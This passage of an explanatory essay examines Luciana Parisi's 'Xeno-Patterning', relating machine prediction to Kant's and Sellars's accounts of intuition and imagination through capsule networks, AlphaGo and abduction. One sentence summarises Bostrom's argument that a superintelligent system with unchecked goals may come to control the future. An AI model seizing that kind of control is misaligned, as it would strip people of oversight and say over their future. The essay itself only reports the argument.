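# Luciana Parisi's "Xeno-Patterning": machine prediction as intuition and imagination

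## The essay, its publication and the meaning of "xeno"

"Xeno-Patterning: Predictive Intuition and Automated Imagination" is an essay by Luciana Parisi in the philosophy of technology, about whether machines that learn from data think in any way of their own. *Angelaki*, a journal of the theoretical humanities, published it in February 2019 (volume 24, number 1, pages 81 to 97). Parisi is Professor in Critical Humanities in the Program in Literature at Duke University. Her books include *Abstract Sex* (2004), on biotechnology and desire, and *Contagious Architecture* (2013), on computation and space, according to the author's note to her essay *Aimless Automata and Inhuman Techno-Materiality*.

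Many people already picture the future as settled, either by planet-wide automation or by the Singularity, the predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and improves itself without limit. In the essay's abstract, Parisi asks whether anyone can still "re-introduce alienness in machine thinking beyond a master pattern that knows it all" if this picture has taken hold. A master pattern here is a single scheme that already has a place for everything, including what has not happened yet.

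Her answer is yes, and she bases it on ordinary machine learning. She argues that neural networks, in making predictions, generate counterfactual models, which describe what would be the case if something false were true. These models reach what nobody has yet thought, and they produce percepts and concepts that belong to the machine and are algorithmic, not optical. Because a network works by trial and error, it can always be wrong, and Parisi holds that this fallibility defies the master pattern from inside the system. Her literary example is Mary, the telepath in Octavia Butler's novel *Mind of My Mind* (1977). She does not define "xeno-patterning" in the abstract. The most natural reading is the forming of patterns in machine thinking that no prior scheme, human or technical, laid down.

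Monoskop's wiki page *Luciana Parisi* lists four of her papers on computation and reasoning from 2019 alone. This reading of "Xeno-Patterning" is based on its abstract and bibliography, on another of these papers, "The Alien Subject of AI", and on a 2021 text in which Parisi returned to the same novel and the same term. For steps in the argument that these sources leave out, it draws on the works Parisi cites.

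A neural network is a stack of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. The last layer's output is the prediction. Hinton (2021) points out in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies* that what a unit does depends on its weights. Suppose a network has only one unit, with a single weight of 0.5 and no further function. Given the input 2, it predicts 1. If the right answer is 3, the prediction is off by 2 and the squared error is 4. Calculus shows that raising the weight will reduce the error, so the training program raises it a little, say to 0.9. The prediction is now 1.8 and the squared error 1.44. A large network repeats this cycle with millions or billions of weights over a vast number of examples, which is why VentureBeat, reporting on a design called capsule networks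 that Parisi also cites, describes the connections as adjusting slowly. Engineers choose the layout, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody writes down the final weights, so in that sense a network does come to predict what nobody programmed. Parisi treats "programmed" as equivalent to "known", which is a larger claim, since a pattern that no engineer wrote into the machine may still be present in the examples.

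### The Alien in place of the Other

The essay belongs to a special issue called "Alien Vectors: Accelerationism, Xenofeminism, Inhumanism", edited by the philosophers James Trafford and Pete Wolfendale. Routledge published the issue as a book, *Alien Vectors*, on 15 October 2019. Parisi's essay is the sixth of ten chapters and the last in the part on posthumanism, which is followed by the part on alienation.

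The editors, Trafford and Wolfendale, want to replace the Other, which critical theorists have used for decades to name whoever or whatever a dominant order excludes. Their introduction complains of "a surfeit of alterity". They argue that theorists have made the Other so abstract, an endless remainder that reason and representation never reach, that nothing definite can be said about it. People then fall back on familiar ideas of what communities, sexes and bodies naturally are, and keep relying on unstated universal claims while publicly rejecting such claims. The editors think the Alien might do better because alienation is something that happens to people, an exile from supposed natural harmonies, which they consider a gain in freedom. They also recognize that talk of alien forces can repackage old prejudices as something sublime and strange.

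The issue brings together three currents that share this liking for alienation. One of them, left accelerationism, applies it to the economy. Benjamin Noys introduced the word "accelerationism" for a trend in French theory that began with Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's *Anti-Oedipus*, and took the trend to imply "the worse the better". Trafford and Wolfendale call this a lasting misunderstanding. They say all accelerationists want to speed up the good tendencies in capitalism at the expense of the bad, but disagree about which are which. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek wrote the left-wing manifesto, and later called for embracing the automation of work and supporting a universal basic income during the transition out of capitalism.

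Xenofeminism is the work of Laboria Cuboniks, a collective of six whose name is an anagram of Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of mathematicians. The members recall in CCCB Lab's *New Vectors from Xenofeminism* that they met in Berlin in 2014, at a conference on rationalism that Wolfendale and the philosopher Reza Negarestani had organised. In their 2015 manifesto, which appears in the journal Glass Bead, they call alienation "the labour of freedom's construction", refuse to let nature settle any political question, and declare that "Xenofeminism is a rationalism". They grant that men have dominated the history of science, but argue that to conclude that reason is male by nature would be to concede defeat. In the critique *Appropriating the Alien*, Goh (2019) reads the manifesto as a feminist reply to Williams and Srnicek, and reports that "accelero-feminism" was one of the names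 circulating before the collective settled on "xenofeminism".

The last current, rationalist inhumanism, is mainly Negarestani's. It holds that the part of humanism worth keeping is the ability to give reasons, judge by rules and revise those rules. Humanists tied what they valued to the human species, but rationalist inhumanism treats this ability as a function that human biology and history do not define. Human beings happen to have it, and in principle a machine could too.

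### What the prefix carries

*Xenos* is Greek for stranger, foreigner or guest. Parisi and the xenofeminists both treat alienation as productive and reject nature as a standard; in "The Alien Subject of AI", Parisi explains "alien" as "denaturalised". Yet the eighteen works in the bibliography of "Xeno-Patterning", which range from Kant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, include no xenofeminist text and nothing by Williams, Srnicek or Negarestani. Within the essay, the link to xenofeminism therefore seems to rest on the prefix and on the other pieces in the same issue.

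The link is more direct outside the essay. In *Superior Forms of Corruption*, Prokopenko (2021) quotes Parisi's 2017 essay "Automate Sex", in which she recommended reading the manifesto as "an exercise in hyperstition", meaning a fiction that helps bring about what it describes. Prokopenko also quotes a 2016 interview in which Parisi was more reserved. She said that feminists cannot simply take reason back, because patriarchy and colonialism became enterprises of domination in its name, and because machines have meanwhile changed its logic from within. The claim about machines is close to the starting point of "Xeno-Patterning".

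Prokopenko also supplies what may be the best explanation of the prefix, from Helen Hester's book *Xenofeminism* (2018). Hester, one of the six members of Laboria Cuboniks, locates the xeno partly in mutation, in the chance that repetition might let a difference emerge. This fits a neural network surprisingly well, since training repeats one small operation an enormous number of times and produces a pattern that nobody specified. Parisi later describes xeno-patterns as "alien patterns of imagination" in her half of Parisi and Goodman (2021), *Golemology, Machines of Flight, and SF Capital*.

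The title may have a second source in Butler, since "Xeno-Patterning" seems to combine the names of two of her series, *Xenogenesis* and *Patternmaster*. *The Bloomsbury Handbook to Octavia E. Butler* lists both among her major sequences, and *Mind of My Mind* belongs to *Patternmaster*. Parisi also knew *Xenogenesis*. She and Antonia Majaca opened *The Incomputable and Instrumental Possibility* (2016) with the *Lilith's Brood* trilogy, which is the later name for that series. The link is a guess from the titles, though a fairly safe one.

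Lushetich (2021), in *How many angels can dance on the head of a pin?*, traces the description of machine thought as alien to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1976 meant it as a warning that an intelligence foreign to human concerns should not take certain decisions for humans. Parisi instead treats this strangeness as a resource and locates it in computation itself, including its limits. Bunz (2020), in *Aesthetics of New AI*, describes Parisi's earlier work similarly, as an exploration of computers' blind spots that challenges the assumption that algorithms only proceed step by step.

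Hester's own contribution to the issue, *Sapience + Care* (2019), takes a quite different, xenofeminist approach to the theme. She asks how a manifesto that relies on reason, justice and emancipation can also belong to posthumanism, the family of views that denies humans special privileges. She keeps a place for the human on practical grounds, because people have done exceptional damage to the planet and somebody has to be able to answer for it. She borrows Donna Haraway's word "response-ability" for the capacity and the duty to do so. "Sapience + care" joins the power to reason with an awareness of how much the reasoner depends on other people, machines and organisms. She takes from her colleague Diann Bauer the argument that alienation, the distance that allows people to examine and govern themselves, began when humans could first reason beyond their biological needs.

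Parisi looks for alienness in how a machine forms patterns, and her abstract doesn't name anyone who would be responsible for the results. She and Hester come closest in their treatment of error. Hester follows the philosopher Lawrence Becker in counting error-correction among the common abilities that make up practical reasoning, and a neural network corrects errors too. But Hester adds that reason can come to examine and revise its own principles. The learning procedure described above does not do this, because it changes the weights but not the measure of error that the engineers chose.

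### Neither exit nor repurposing

"The Alien Subject of AI", published in the journal *Subjectivity* a month after "Xeno-Patterning", shows how far Parisi stands from accelerationism. In it she considers two political responses to automation and finds both inadequate. The first, the "cybernetic hypothesis", takes its name from a 2001 text by the French collective Tiqqun. Tiqqun sees cybernetics, the science of control through feedback, as a programme of government that breaks people up into data, tests how they react and steers them accordingly. On this view, the only answer left is to leave the network or become illegible to it. Parisi's example of such tactics is the artist Adam Harvey's project CV Dazzle, which uses hair and make-up to hide a face from recognition software. She objects that machines will learn to recognise what escapes them today. She also argues that someone who could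 step outside the network would have to think and act independently of the instruments they use, and that automation has put this self-determining subject in doubt.

The "accelerationist hypothesis" recommends the opposite, which is to keep the machines and change their purpose. Parisi discusses it mainly through the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri, who wants workers to take over the knowledge stored in automated systems and use it to shorten hours, raise wages and fund an income for everyone. She credits this view with dropping the blanket hostility to instruments. But she objects that it still treats the machine as a servant, a neutral device that capital's opponents could take over and put to better use. She argues that a technique retains the history that shaped it, and that a political will applied from outside does not remove that history. She asks for whom, and for what kind of humanity,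 these algorithms would now work.

Parisi's alternative to accelerationism is an "alien hypothesis". She argues that computing machines have begun to work from hypotheses and revise rules based on results, so the instrument of thought has become a kind of thought, and that a politics of technology should start from this change. Her criticism of accelerationism is stronger than her alternative. A basic income is definite enough that people can argue about whether it would work. Parisi proposes nothing so definite, and she concedes that it is too early to call machines subjects that know and change their own rules.

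### Parisi, Negarestani and a shared source

It is harder to tell how far Parisi is from rationalist inhumanism. Mentor (2025), in *Objeto alien, extração infinita, ou das inteligências artificiais*, compares Parisi and Negarestani as two models for thinking about AI. For Negarestani, as Mentor reconstructs him, a system is intelligent when it takes part in giving, checking and revising reasons under shared norms. An AI could become a rational subject by joining this practice, and a community of such systems could make its own laws. Parisi starts from the incomputable, which no algorithm can fully decide or calculate, however long it runs. The machines she describes drift from their initial models and change their own operating conditions. Mentor describes the dispute as "between reason and fracture". He also cites Elzahra Osman's objection that Negarestani's universal reason, even when open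 to revision, admits only differences that can be put in reason's own language.

There is much truth in this opposition, but it is too simple for "Xeno-Patterning". Mentor names the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars among Negarestani's sources, and Parisi cites two works by Sellars, one of them on imagination in Kant. Her abstract also uses his term "image-models", the models of objects that imagination builds from sensation under the guidance of concepts. For Sellars, having a concept is a matter of rules, because one has to know what follows from applying it and what would count against doing so. It is hard to borrow his image-models without accepting these norms. Parisi also objects that the Singularity aims "to debunk logic from thinking", and she would be unlikely to make this objection if she had chosen fracture over reason.

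In Parisi and Goodman (2021), Parisi takes from Sellars the idea of "sheer receptivity", an intake of the world that does not yet involve concepts, which join it only in a second moment. This suggests that Mentor's contrast still holds, but as a disagreement about what comes first. Parisi starts from what arrives before there are any concepts, whereas Negarestani starts from the norms that make something a concept.

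Parisi cannot put off the question of norms for long, because her argument depends on predictions being fallible, and a prediction can be wrong only by some standard. Negarestani can say that a community of reasoners sets and revises that standard. In a neural network, however, the standard is the measure of error, which engineers choose before training begins.

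## How machine prediction is read as intuition and imagination

Measuring a prediction's error shows how far off it is, but not what the network formed in making it. Parisi says the network forms percepts and concepts that are "not of an optical nature". She probably means that the network works on numbers, and that the patterns it finds in them need not look like anything. She cannot mean that light plays no part, since a camera usually supplies the picture. In an example from *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2020), a person recognises a handwritten zero as a sort of upright oval, while a network trained on thousands of scanned zeros detects patterns of darker and lighter pixels, which it receives as a grid of numbers.

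"Percept" and "concept" are philosophical terms, as are "intuition" and "imagination" in Parisi's subtitle. She takes them from Kant and from Sellars's reading of Kant, where they have fairly exact meanings.

### From a red patch to an apple

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, an intuition is a representation that relates immediately to its object, and people have one only when an object affects their senses. When someone looks at an apple on a table, light from its red side produces a sensation, and through that sensation the viewer has this particular apple in view. The concept "apple" is general because it applies to all apples without presenting any particular one.

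Imagination has to bring the two together. Kant defines it as the ability to represent an object that is not present, but he thinks it is also at work while the apple is in view, because the senses deliver impressions without combining them. It relies on a schema, which is a rule for producing pictures that fit a concept. A single stored picture would not be enough. Kant argues in the *Critique* that any drawing of a triangle is right-angled, obtuse or acute, so none matches the concept of a triangle in general. Similarly, any picture of an apple shows a red one or a green one. A rule does not have this limitation. For example, anyone who can count knows how to make a picture of a thousand dots, even though nobody can take it in at a glance. Kant called the mind's way of applying such rules to what it senses "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul", and thought people were unlikely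 ever to find out how it works.

Some concepts have no visible mark. A viewer sees a hand push an apple and then sees the apple roll off the table, but does not see the causing. Kant links the concept of cause to what we see through a schema made of time, in which one thing follows another according to a rule. He calls schemata of this kind transcendental. *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* explains that he used the word for the conditions that make experience possible. When Parisi writes that alien image-models are ready to take over a "transcendental schema", she is therefore making a more ambitious claim than if she had meant the schemata of visible things.

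Sellars himself used the example of an apple, which Parra Jiménez (2023) describes in detail in *Sellarsian image-models and Kantian Imagination*. The viewer sees only the red side facing her, yet she sees the apple as having a red back, white flesh, coolness and juice. Sellars held that she imagines these hidden features rather than merely believing in them, and that this makes them present in her experience. The whole that her imagination builds in this way is the image-model.

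In *Sentience and Sapience*, Sachs (2017) adds two details that matter for machines: an image-model always has a point of view, unlike the concept of an apple, and building one also involves modelling the perceiver's own body. Sachs interprets the awareness of the apple's white flesh as a store of expectations about what one would sense on biting into it. If that is right, ordinary perception already contains a good deal of prediction, which makes the phrase "predictive intuition" less strange than it first appears.

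Sellars's account also creates a problem for Parisi, who starts from what arrives before concepts. Sellars models an intuition on the phrase "this apple", as distinct from the judgement "this is an apple", and "this apple" already uses a concept. Parisi's starting point can therefore be bare sensation, but not intuition in Sellars's sense.

### The same chain in a network

The table shows one way to match Kant's stages to the parts of a network that labels photographs. The abstract does not make these matches, so the table also shows how much of each one comes from Parisi.

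| Stage | With the apple | In the network | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensation | Light from the red side affects the eye | Pixel values enter the first layer | Reconstruction |
| Intuition | This apple, here and now | Features that the middle layers pick out | "Machine percepts" is Parisi's term; the place in the network is reconstruction |
| Image-model | The unseen back and the white flesh | A prediction of something missing from the input | "Image-models" is in the abstract, but about Butler's Mary |
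| Schema | The rule for picturing apples | The trained weights | Reconstruction |
| Concept | "Apple" | The output category | "Machine concepts" is Parisi's term; Fazi links concept and output |

Kant's schema is the best match for a trained network. The network's weights work like a rule that covers countless pictures without being a picture itself, and engineers find them nearly as hard to interpret as Kant expected the hidden art of schematism to be. Sellars's image-model is the worst match, because a network that answers "apple" has predicted only a name, not the apple's flesh or its far side. To get closer to Sellars's account, a network would have to predict how the object is positioned and what its unseen parts are like.

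### Capsules

Parisi cites a design that does some of this. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, divided the layers of a network into small groups of neurons, which they called capsules. An ordinary neuron passes on a single number. A capsule passes on a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. The arrow's length stands for the probability that a certain thing is in the image, and its direction for the thing's properties, such as position, size and tilt. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, a "squashing" function shortens the capsule's total input *s* without turning it:

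v = (|s|² / (1 + |s|²)) · (s / |s|)

An input of length 3 comes out with length 0.9, and an input of length 0.1 with length 0.01.

Each capsule then makes predictions for the capsules above it. Suppose lower capsule *i* has registered a stem that leans to the left. The network multiplies the capsule's output uᵢ by a matrix of learned weights, Wᵢⱼ, which encodes how a stem sits on a whole apple. The product, pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ, is a prediction of where the apple is and how it leans. Another matrix gives a prediction for a pear. Every higher capsule *j* adds up the predictions that arrive from below, each multiplied by a coupling coefficient, so that sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼpᵢⱼ. The coefficients depend on scores bᵢⱼ, which start at zero:

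cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

"Routing by agreement" changes the scores. The program compares each prediction with the higher capsule's actual output by taking their scalar product, which is large when both arrows are long and point the same way, and adds the result to the score:

bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + vⱼ · pᵢⱼ

If apple and pear are the only candidates, the stem capsule starts with a coupling of 0.5 to each. If the other parts of the image fit an apple, the agreement might be 0.8 for the apple and −0.2 for the pear. These become the scores. Their exponentials are about 2.23 and 0.82, and dividing each by their sum, about 3.04, gives new couplings of 0.73 and 0.27. More of the stem's output now goes to the apple capsule, and the next round starts from these couplings. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) notes that routing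 runs during testing as well as training, so the couplings adjust to each new image even after the weights have stopped changing.

Among Parisi's technical sources, capsule networks come closest to Kant and Sellars. The matrix stores the relation between a part and a whole for any viewpoint, much as a schema does. The arrow describes one particular apple at one particular tilt, which is close to Sellars's "this apple". Sabour and colleagues also gave their network something like the ability to picture things by training a second network, a decoder, to redraw a handwritten digit from the 16 numbers in the winning capsule.

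But engineers designed much of this structure. They decided that the network should represent wholes through their parts, that a vector's length should indicate whether something is present, and that agreement among the parts' predictions should count as evidence for a whole. Training set the values in the matrices. So the features that make capsules look most Kantian are poor examples of xeno-patterning.

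As engineering, the 2017 results were promising but uneven. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the capsule network had an error rate of 0.25 per cent. A conventional convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over an image, had an error rate of 0.39 per cent with more than four times as many adjustable parameters. The team then tested a capsule network and a conventional one, each about 99.2 per cent accurate on ordinary digits, on affNIST, a set of slightly distorted digits unlike those in training. The capsule network got 79 per cent right and the conventional one 66 per cent. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, however, seven capsule networks working together still had an error rate of 10.6 per cent, about the same as conventional networks when they were first tried on that set. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the photographs'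 cluttered backgrounds, because capsules do best when they can account for everything in an image.

Capsules remained a specialist research topic, and work on them continued in 2024. *Shifting Capsule Networks from the Cloud to the Deep Edge* (2021) describes a successor, matrix capsules, which was expected to need fewer parameters and give better results on more complex images. Recent large models use a different design, the transformer, whose central operation is called attention. Sabour and colleagues had also used that term to describe their routing.

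### AlphaGo's intuition and its search

Parisi also cites Greg Kohs's documentary about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. "Not optical" is literally true of AlphaGo, because its input is the arrangement of stones on a board rather than an image. When people call its play intuitive, as they often did, or when Fazi says she thinks Go needs more intuitive skills than chess, they mean an experienced player's hunches, not intuition in Kant's sense.

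AlphaGo combines neural networks with a search program. Its policy network gives every legal move a probability, and the engineers first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players. Its value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. On each pass, it follows moves the policy network rates as likely, tries replies, evaluates the position it reaches and uses the result to update its estimates of the earlier moves. After many passes, AlphaGo plays the move the search has explored most.

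The most famous result is move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo won. Professional commentators at first suspected that the move, a black stone on the fifth line, was a mistake. The policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. So the component most like a trained player's hunch had almost ruled the move out, and AlphaGo chose it because of what it found by searching ahead.

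The ratings of AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor that learned only by playing against itself, give a rough idea of how much the search contributed. DeepMind rated it at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144) and well below the one that beat Lee (3,739). The network alone was therefore a very strong player, but most of the system's margin over human players came from explicit search. Fazi notes that some computer scientists resist calling such systems black boxes because the networks sit inside conventional software whose strategy is known.

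The search may be more useful to Parisi's argument than the policy network. It works through positions that are not on the board, which fits Kant's definition of imagination better than anything in the policy network fits his definition of intuition. Move 37 also supports her claim that a machine can reach what people had not thought of. But programmers wrote the search procedure and the rules of Go define winning, so the novelty arose within a scheme that people had already fixed.

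### An object for whom?

Everything described so far could be sorting. Kant's intuition presents an object to a subject who can attach "I think" to it. A feature vector may only put similar inputs close together, and a coin-sorting machine does the same with coins without perceiving them.

How serious this is depends partly on how one reads Kant. Parra Jiménez describes a standard reading, which he associates with Henry Allison, on which all combining of sense impressions is judgement, and judging requires a grasp of the difference between how one takes things to be and how they are. No image classifier grasps this difference. Parra Jiménez follows Sellars instead and separates the combining that goes on in perception from judgement. This helps Parisi a little, because a network that judges nothing might still combine sense impressions. But Parra Jiménez, too, holds that combining is something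 a subject does. Sellars's image-model also includes the perceiver's body, whereas a capsule records a digit's tilt relative to the edges of the image and does not represent a viewer.

Evans's system in *The Apperception Engine* shows roughly what a stricter Kantian would require. It must connect its intuitions through relations that satisfy explicit conditions of unity, and Evans derives the categories, Kant's most basic concepts, from those relations. An ordinary network can reach its target without meeting any such conditions.

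Parisi's best reply is in another article from the same year, *Media Ontology and Transcendental Instrumentality* (Parisi, 2019), which turns from Kant to the American pragmatist John Dewey. For Dewey, data are "things by which we know rather than things known". A datum is a suggestion that an inquirer tries out, compares with others, and keeps or drops, and the object of knowledge takes shape in the process. On this view, the right question about a feature vector would be whether it advances the inquiry, rather than whether it presents an object.

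Parisi's main example is Fito Segrera's installation *1 & N Chairs* (2017), which builds on Joseph Kosuth's *One and Three Chairs*. Segrera connects a camera, image-recognition software and an internet search, and the system keeps producing new interpretations of a chair, including chairs nobody had put into it. She regards this as an experiment in which the means generate new ends.

The reply has some force, and AlphaGo may illustrate it better than the chairs do. The value network's estimate is a suggestion in Dewey's sense, because the search tests it by looking further and often overrides it. But AlphaGo's end is always to win. The results do change in Segrera's installation, with the help of a random generator, but Parisi never describes the system rejecting an interpretation because it fits badly, as Dewey's inquirer routinely does.

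Parisi asks how to tell what machines really learn from what is "simply a reproduction of the already known". Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and homophobic patterns online in 2016, is a clear case of reproduction. She contrasts it with a video installation by Zach Blas and Jemima Wyman in which a revived Tay reflects on her past and doubts what she learned. This Tay is a fictional character, so she can illustrate what going beyond reproduction would look like, but she isn't evidence that any machine has done so. If data are means of inquiry, as Parisi suggests, machine prediction may count as a kind of thinking, but there is less reason to call it intuition.

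### Whether people can read machine concepts

Without comparing the machine to a perceiver, Fazi argues that the abstractions of deep learning are incommensurable with human ones, meaning that no common standard exists by which to measure them. A network recognises a zero by features that a person would not and could not have abstracted, and people share no experience with the machine on which to base a translation. She borrows the term "incommensurable" from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who applied it to rival scientific theories. Both insisted that such theories can still be compared, and Kuhn held that one can learn to interpret a term that has no equivalent in one's own language. Fazi suspects that researchers who try to translate a network's workings into human terms may find that there was never anything to translate.

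Fazi's argument supports Parisi's view that machine abstraction is a distinct kind, but it is more cautious because Fazi does not equate learning features with forming concepts. The capsule experiments, which also use her example of handwritten digits, count against the stronger part of the argument because some of what the network learned matches properties that people can easily name. Sabour and colleagues changed one of a capsule's 16 numbers at a time and had the decoder redraw the digit. Some numbers controlled the thickness of the stroke, and others controlled the slant or the length of the tail on a 2. One almost always represented width. However, some numbers mixed several properties, and the training encouraged these results by rewarding accurate redrawing.

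Later research has found the same in networks that nobody designed to be readable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal features that stood for Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such a feature does more than group similar inputs, because later steps of the computation use it much as a person uses a concept in an inference. The method gave the team a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

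In a 2025 PNAS paper, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have. They extracted patterns from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, and kept those that seemed to be missing from human games. They then showed four leading grandmasters positions that exemplified these patterns, together with AlphaZero's moves. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind. This is good evidence for Parisi's "machine concepts", but it has no bearing on her "percepts", since a program can have a usable rule about chess positions without seeing a board. The result also fits Kuhn's version of incommensurability better than Fazi's, because the grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without a definition, as people learn a word that their own language lacks.

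## Why error is said to keep machine thinking open

Parisi argues that a machine that learns by trial and error will never arrive at a single scheme that has a place for everything, because it can always be wrong. Forming its own concepts would not be enough to rule out such a scheme. Her abstract states the argument in one dense sentence, and most of the reasons for it have to come from her other papers.

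The master pattern she opposes is the Singularity. Her bibliography includes two well-known books on machines that surpass people. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from the exponential growth of computing to a Singularity in about 2045. He expects people to merge with their machines, and intelligence eventually to spread through the matter of the universe. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives no date and avoids the word "singularity". Bostrom argues that if someone builds a system that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field, it may come to control the future, and that nothing guarantees its goals will be good, because high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

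Kurzweil fits Parisi's description better. In *Critical Computation* (2019), she takes his singularity to mean that one integrated system absorbs all forms of cognition. She contrasts this with a future of many intelligences, from amoebas to robots, and considers the matter far from settled. But neither book's argument depends on a machine that literally "knows it all".

Reconstructed from Parisi's abstract, the argument runs as follows:

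1. A neural network tries to predict what nobody has yet programmed, and so what is not yet known.
2. It does this by trial and error.
3. Its errors are indeterminate: nothing fixes in advance where it will go wrong.
4. Therefore the growth of the network "is never given", and no pattern it forms is final.

The first two steps describe ordinary machine learning, except that they equate "programmed" with "known". The argument depends mostly on the third step, which the abstract does not support. Parisi's other papers support it with two claims: that machines have begun to reason by hypothesis, and that computation contains something no algorithm can calculate.

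### Hypotheses when information is missing

Suppose a building's radiators go cold whenever its boiler fails. Someone who knows this rule and hears that the boiler has failed can deduce that the radiators are cold. Someone who does not know the rule but has seen the radiators go cold after several boiler failures can infer it by induction. Someone who knows the rule and touches a cold radiator may guess, by abduction, that the boiler has failed. Only abduction starts from something that needs explaining, and the guess may be wrong, because a closed valve would also explain the cold radiator.

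*Critical Computation* relies on this division, which comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Parisi holds that deduction produces no new ideas, because the conclusion is already in the premises, and that induction generalises without producing new hypotheses, whereas abduction does produce them. She therefore wants to show that machine learning is more than large-scale induction. She writes that this requires machines to evaluate their errors so that error becomes part of learning.

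"The Alien Subject of AI" makes a similar case. Parisi grants there that some machine learning only amplifies the biases of the society it learns from. Other systems, she says, have to reason hypothetically because information is missing, as in health diagnosis, security and financial risk. In her closing account of the alien hypothesis, she adds the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's idea that abduction preserves ignorance. The person who suspects the boiler can call a heating engineer, but still does not know what is wrong. Parisi regards this ignorance as an advantage because it keeps the inquiry going.

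Her main technical evidence is a program that fills gaps in networks of causes. Inoue, Doncescu and Nabeshima (2013), in *Completing causal networks by meta-level abduction*, represent each event as a node and each direct cause as a link. Two rules define what it is for one event to lead to another:

caused(X, Y) ← connected(X, Y)
caused(X, Y) ← connected(X, Z) ∧ caused(Z, Y)

Y leads to X if Y causes X directly, or if Y leads to some Z that causes X directly. Suppose that in the network a causes b and c causes d, but nothing connects a to d. Someone then observes that a leads to d. The program looks for links that would connect them. One candidate is that b causes c. Another is that b causes something not yet in the network, which causes c.

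That second candidate is more interesting for Parisi, because the program has added an item to its representation of the world. *Meta-Level Abduction* (Inoue, 2015) gives an example from cello playing. Players had found that keeping the arm close to the body makes the sound louder, and the program had to explain why. One of its 52 hypotheses was that keeping the arm close causes some X, which both steadies the bow and makes the wrist flexible. Inoue's diagram labels X as an increase in the upper arm's impedance, roughly its resistance to being moved. But the program's formula contains only the X, so people had to identify the factor whose existence the program had proposed.

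The system is symbolic. It works on formulas in first-order logic, has no neural network weights, and does not learn from examples, although the paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning*. It also does not use trial and error. As Inoue and colleagues explain, the underlying program, SOLAR, finds hypotheses by deduction. It assumes that the observation is false, works out what else would then have to be false, and reverses the result. For example, if a did not lead to d, then, given the other links, b could not cause c. So b causing c would explain why a leads to d.

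This is awkward for Parisi in two ways. She contrasts abduction with deduction, which she says yields nothing new, yet her best example of machine abduction runs on deduction. The program's hypotheses are also not errors waiting for correction, since each one provably explains the observation without contradicting the background knowledge. Within limits the user sets, the program can list all the simplest hypotheses, but choosing among them is the hard part, and only experiments can show which are true. When Inoue removed one link from a network that controls cell division, the program produced 4 hypotheses, and when he removed five it produced 392.

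The other systems that *Critical Computation* discusses are also symbolic. ARCHIMEDES manipulates geometrical diagrams to test the Pythagorean theorem, and Abductive Concept Learning builds logical rules from incomplete data. Parisi's evidence therefore shows that machines can form hypotheses and that neural networks learn from errors, but not that any machine forms hypotheses by learning from errors. She largely acknowledges this, saying that abductive logic "may or may not already be at work" in automated systems and calling their ability to handle the incomputable rudimentary.

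Parisi could have made more use of Inoue and colleagues' work, where some of the reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, one protein may switch on a gene in a living cell, but if a biologist then adds a second protein that blocks the gene, the program withdraws its conclusion that the gene is on. This gives a precise sense in which a pattern is never final, without requiring error or chance.

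Statistical learning may fill part of the gap between the two kinds of machine. Bayesian learning, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives, resembles abduction, but Magnani separates selecting a hypothesis from creating one, and Bayes' rule by itself only selects. Say the engineer initially gives a failed boiler a probability of 0.2 and a closed valve 0.8. The hot tap then also runs cold, which has a probability of 0.9 if the boiler has failed and 0.1 if the valve is closed. The new probability of a failed boiler is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69, so it is now the better explanation of the two. If the real trouble is a broken pump, no amount of evidence will add the pump to the list. A large neural network has a far longer list, which nobody wrote out, so the objection is weaker there but still applies.

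Parisi also says in her abstract that neural networks generate counterfactual models, and her bibliography includes David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973). Lewis held, roughly, that "if the valve were open, the radiator would be warm" is true when the radiator is warm in the possible situations where the valve is open that are otherwise most like the actual one. A network that labels a photograph makes a prediction about the actual world, whereas AlphaGo's search comes much closer to counterfactual modeling because it evaluates what would follow from moves nobody has made. Lewis also supplies a standard by which such a model can be wrong. On his account, however, possibilities do not depend on anyone thinking of them, so it does not support the idea that a machine creates them.

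### The incomputable

Parisi's deeper reason for thinking that error is indeterminate goes back to *Contagious Architecture* (2013), where she argued that computation is its own mode of thought and that incomputable quantities underlie it. In a passage from the book that This Cage Is Worms' *Parisi on Incomputable Algorithms* (2013) reproduces, she insists that the incomputable is part of everyday design and calculation, not a rare breakdown of programming.

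The idea starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose a checker could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would loop forever if the checker's output was "finishes" and stop if the output was "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

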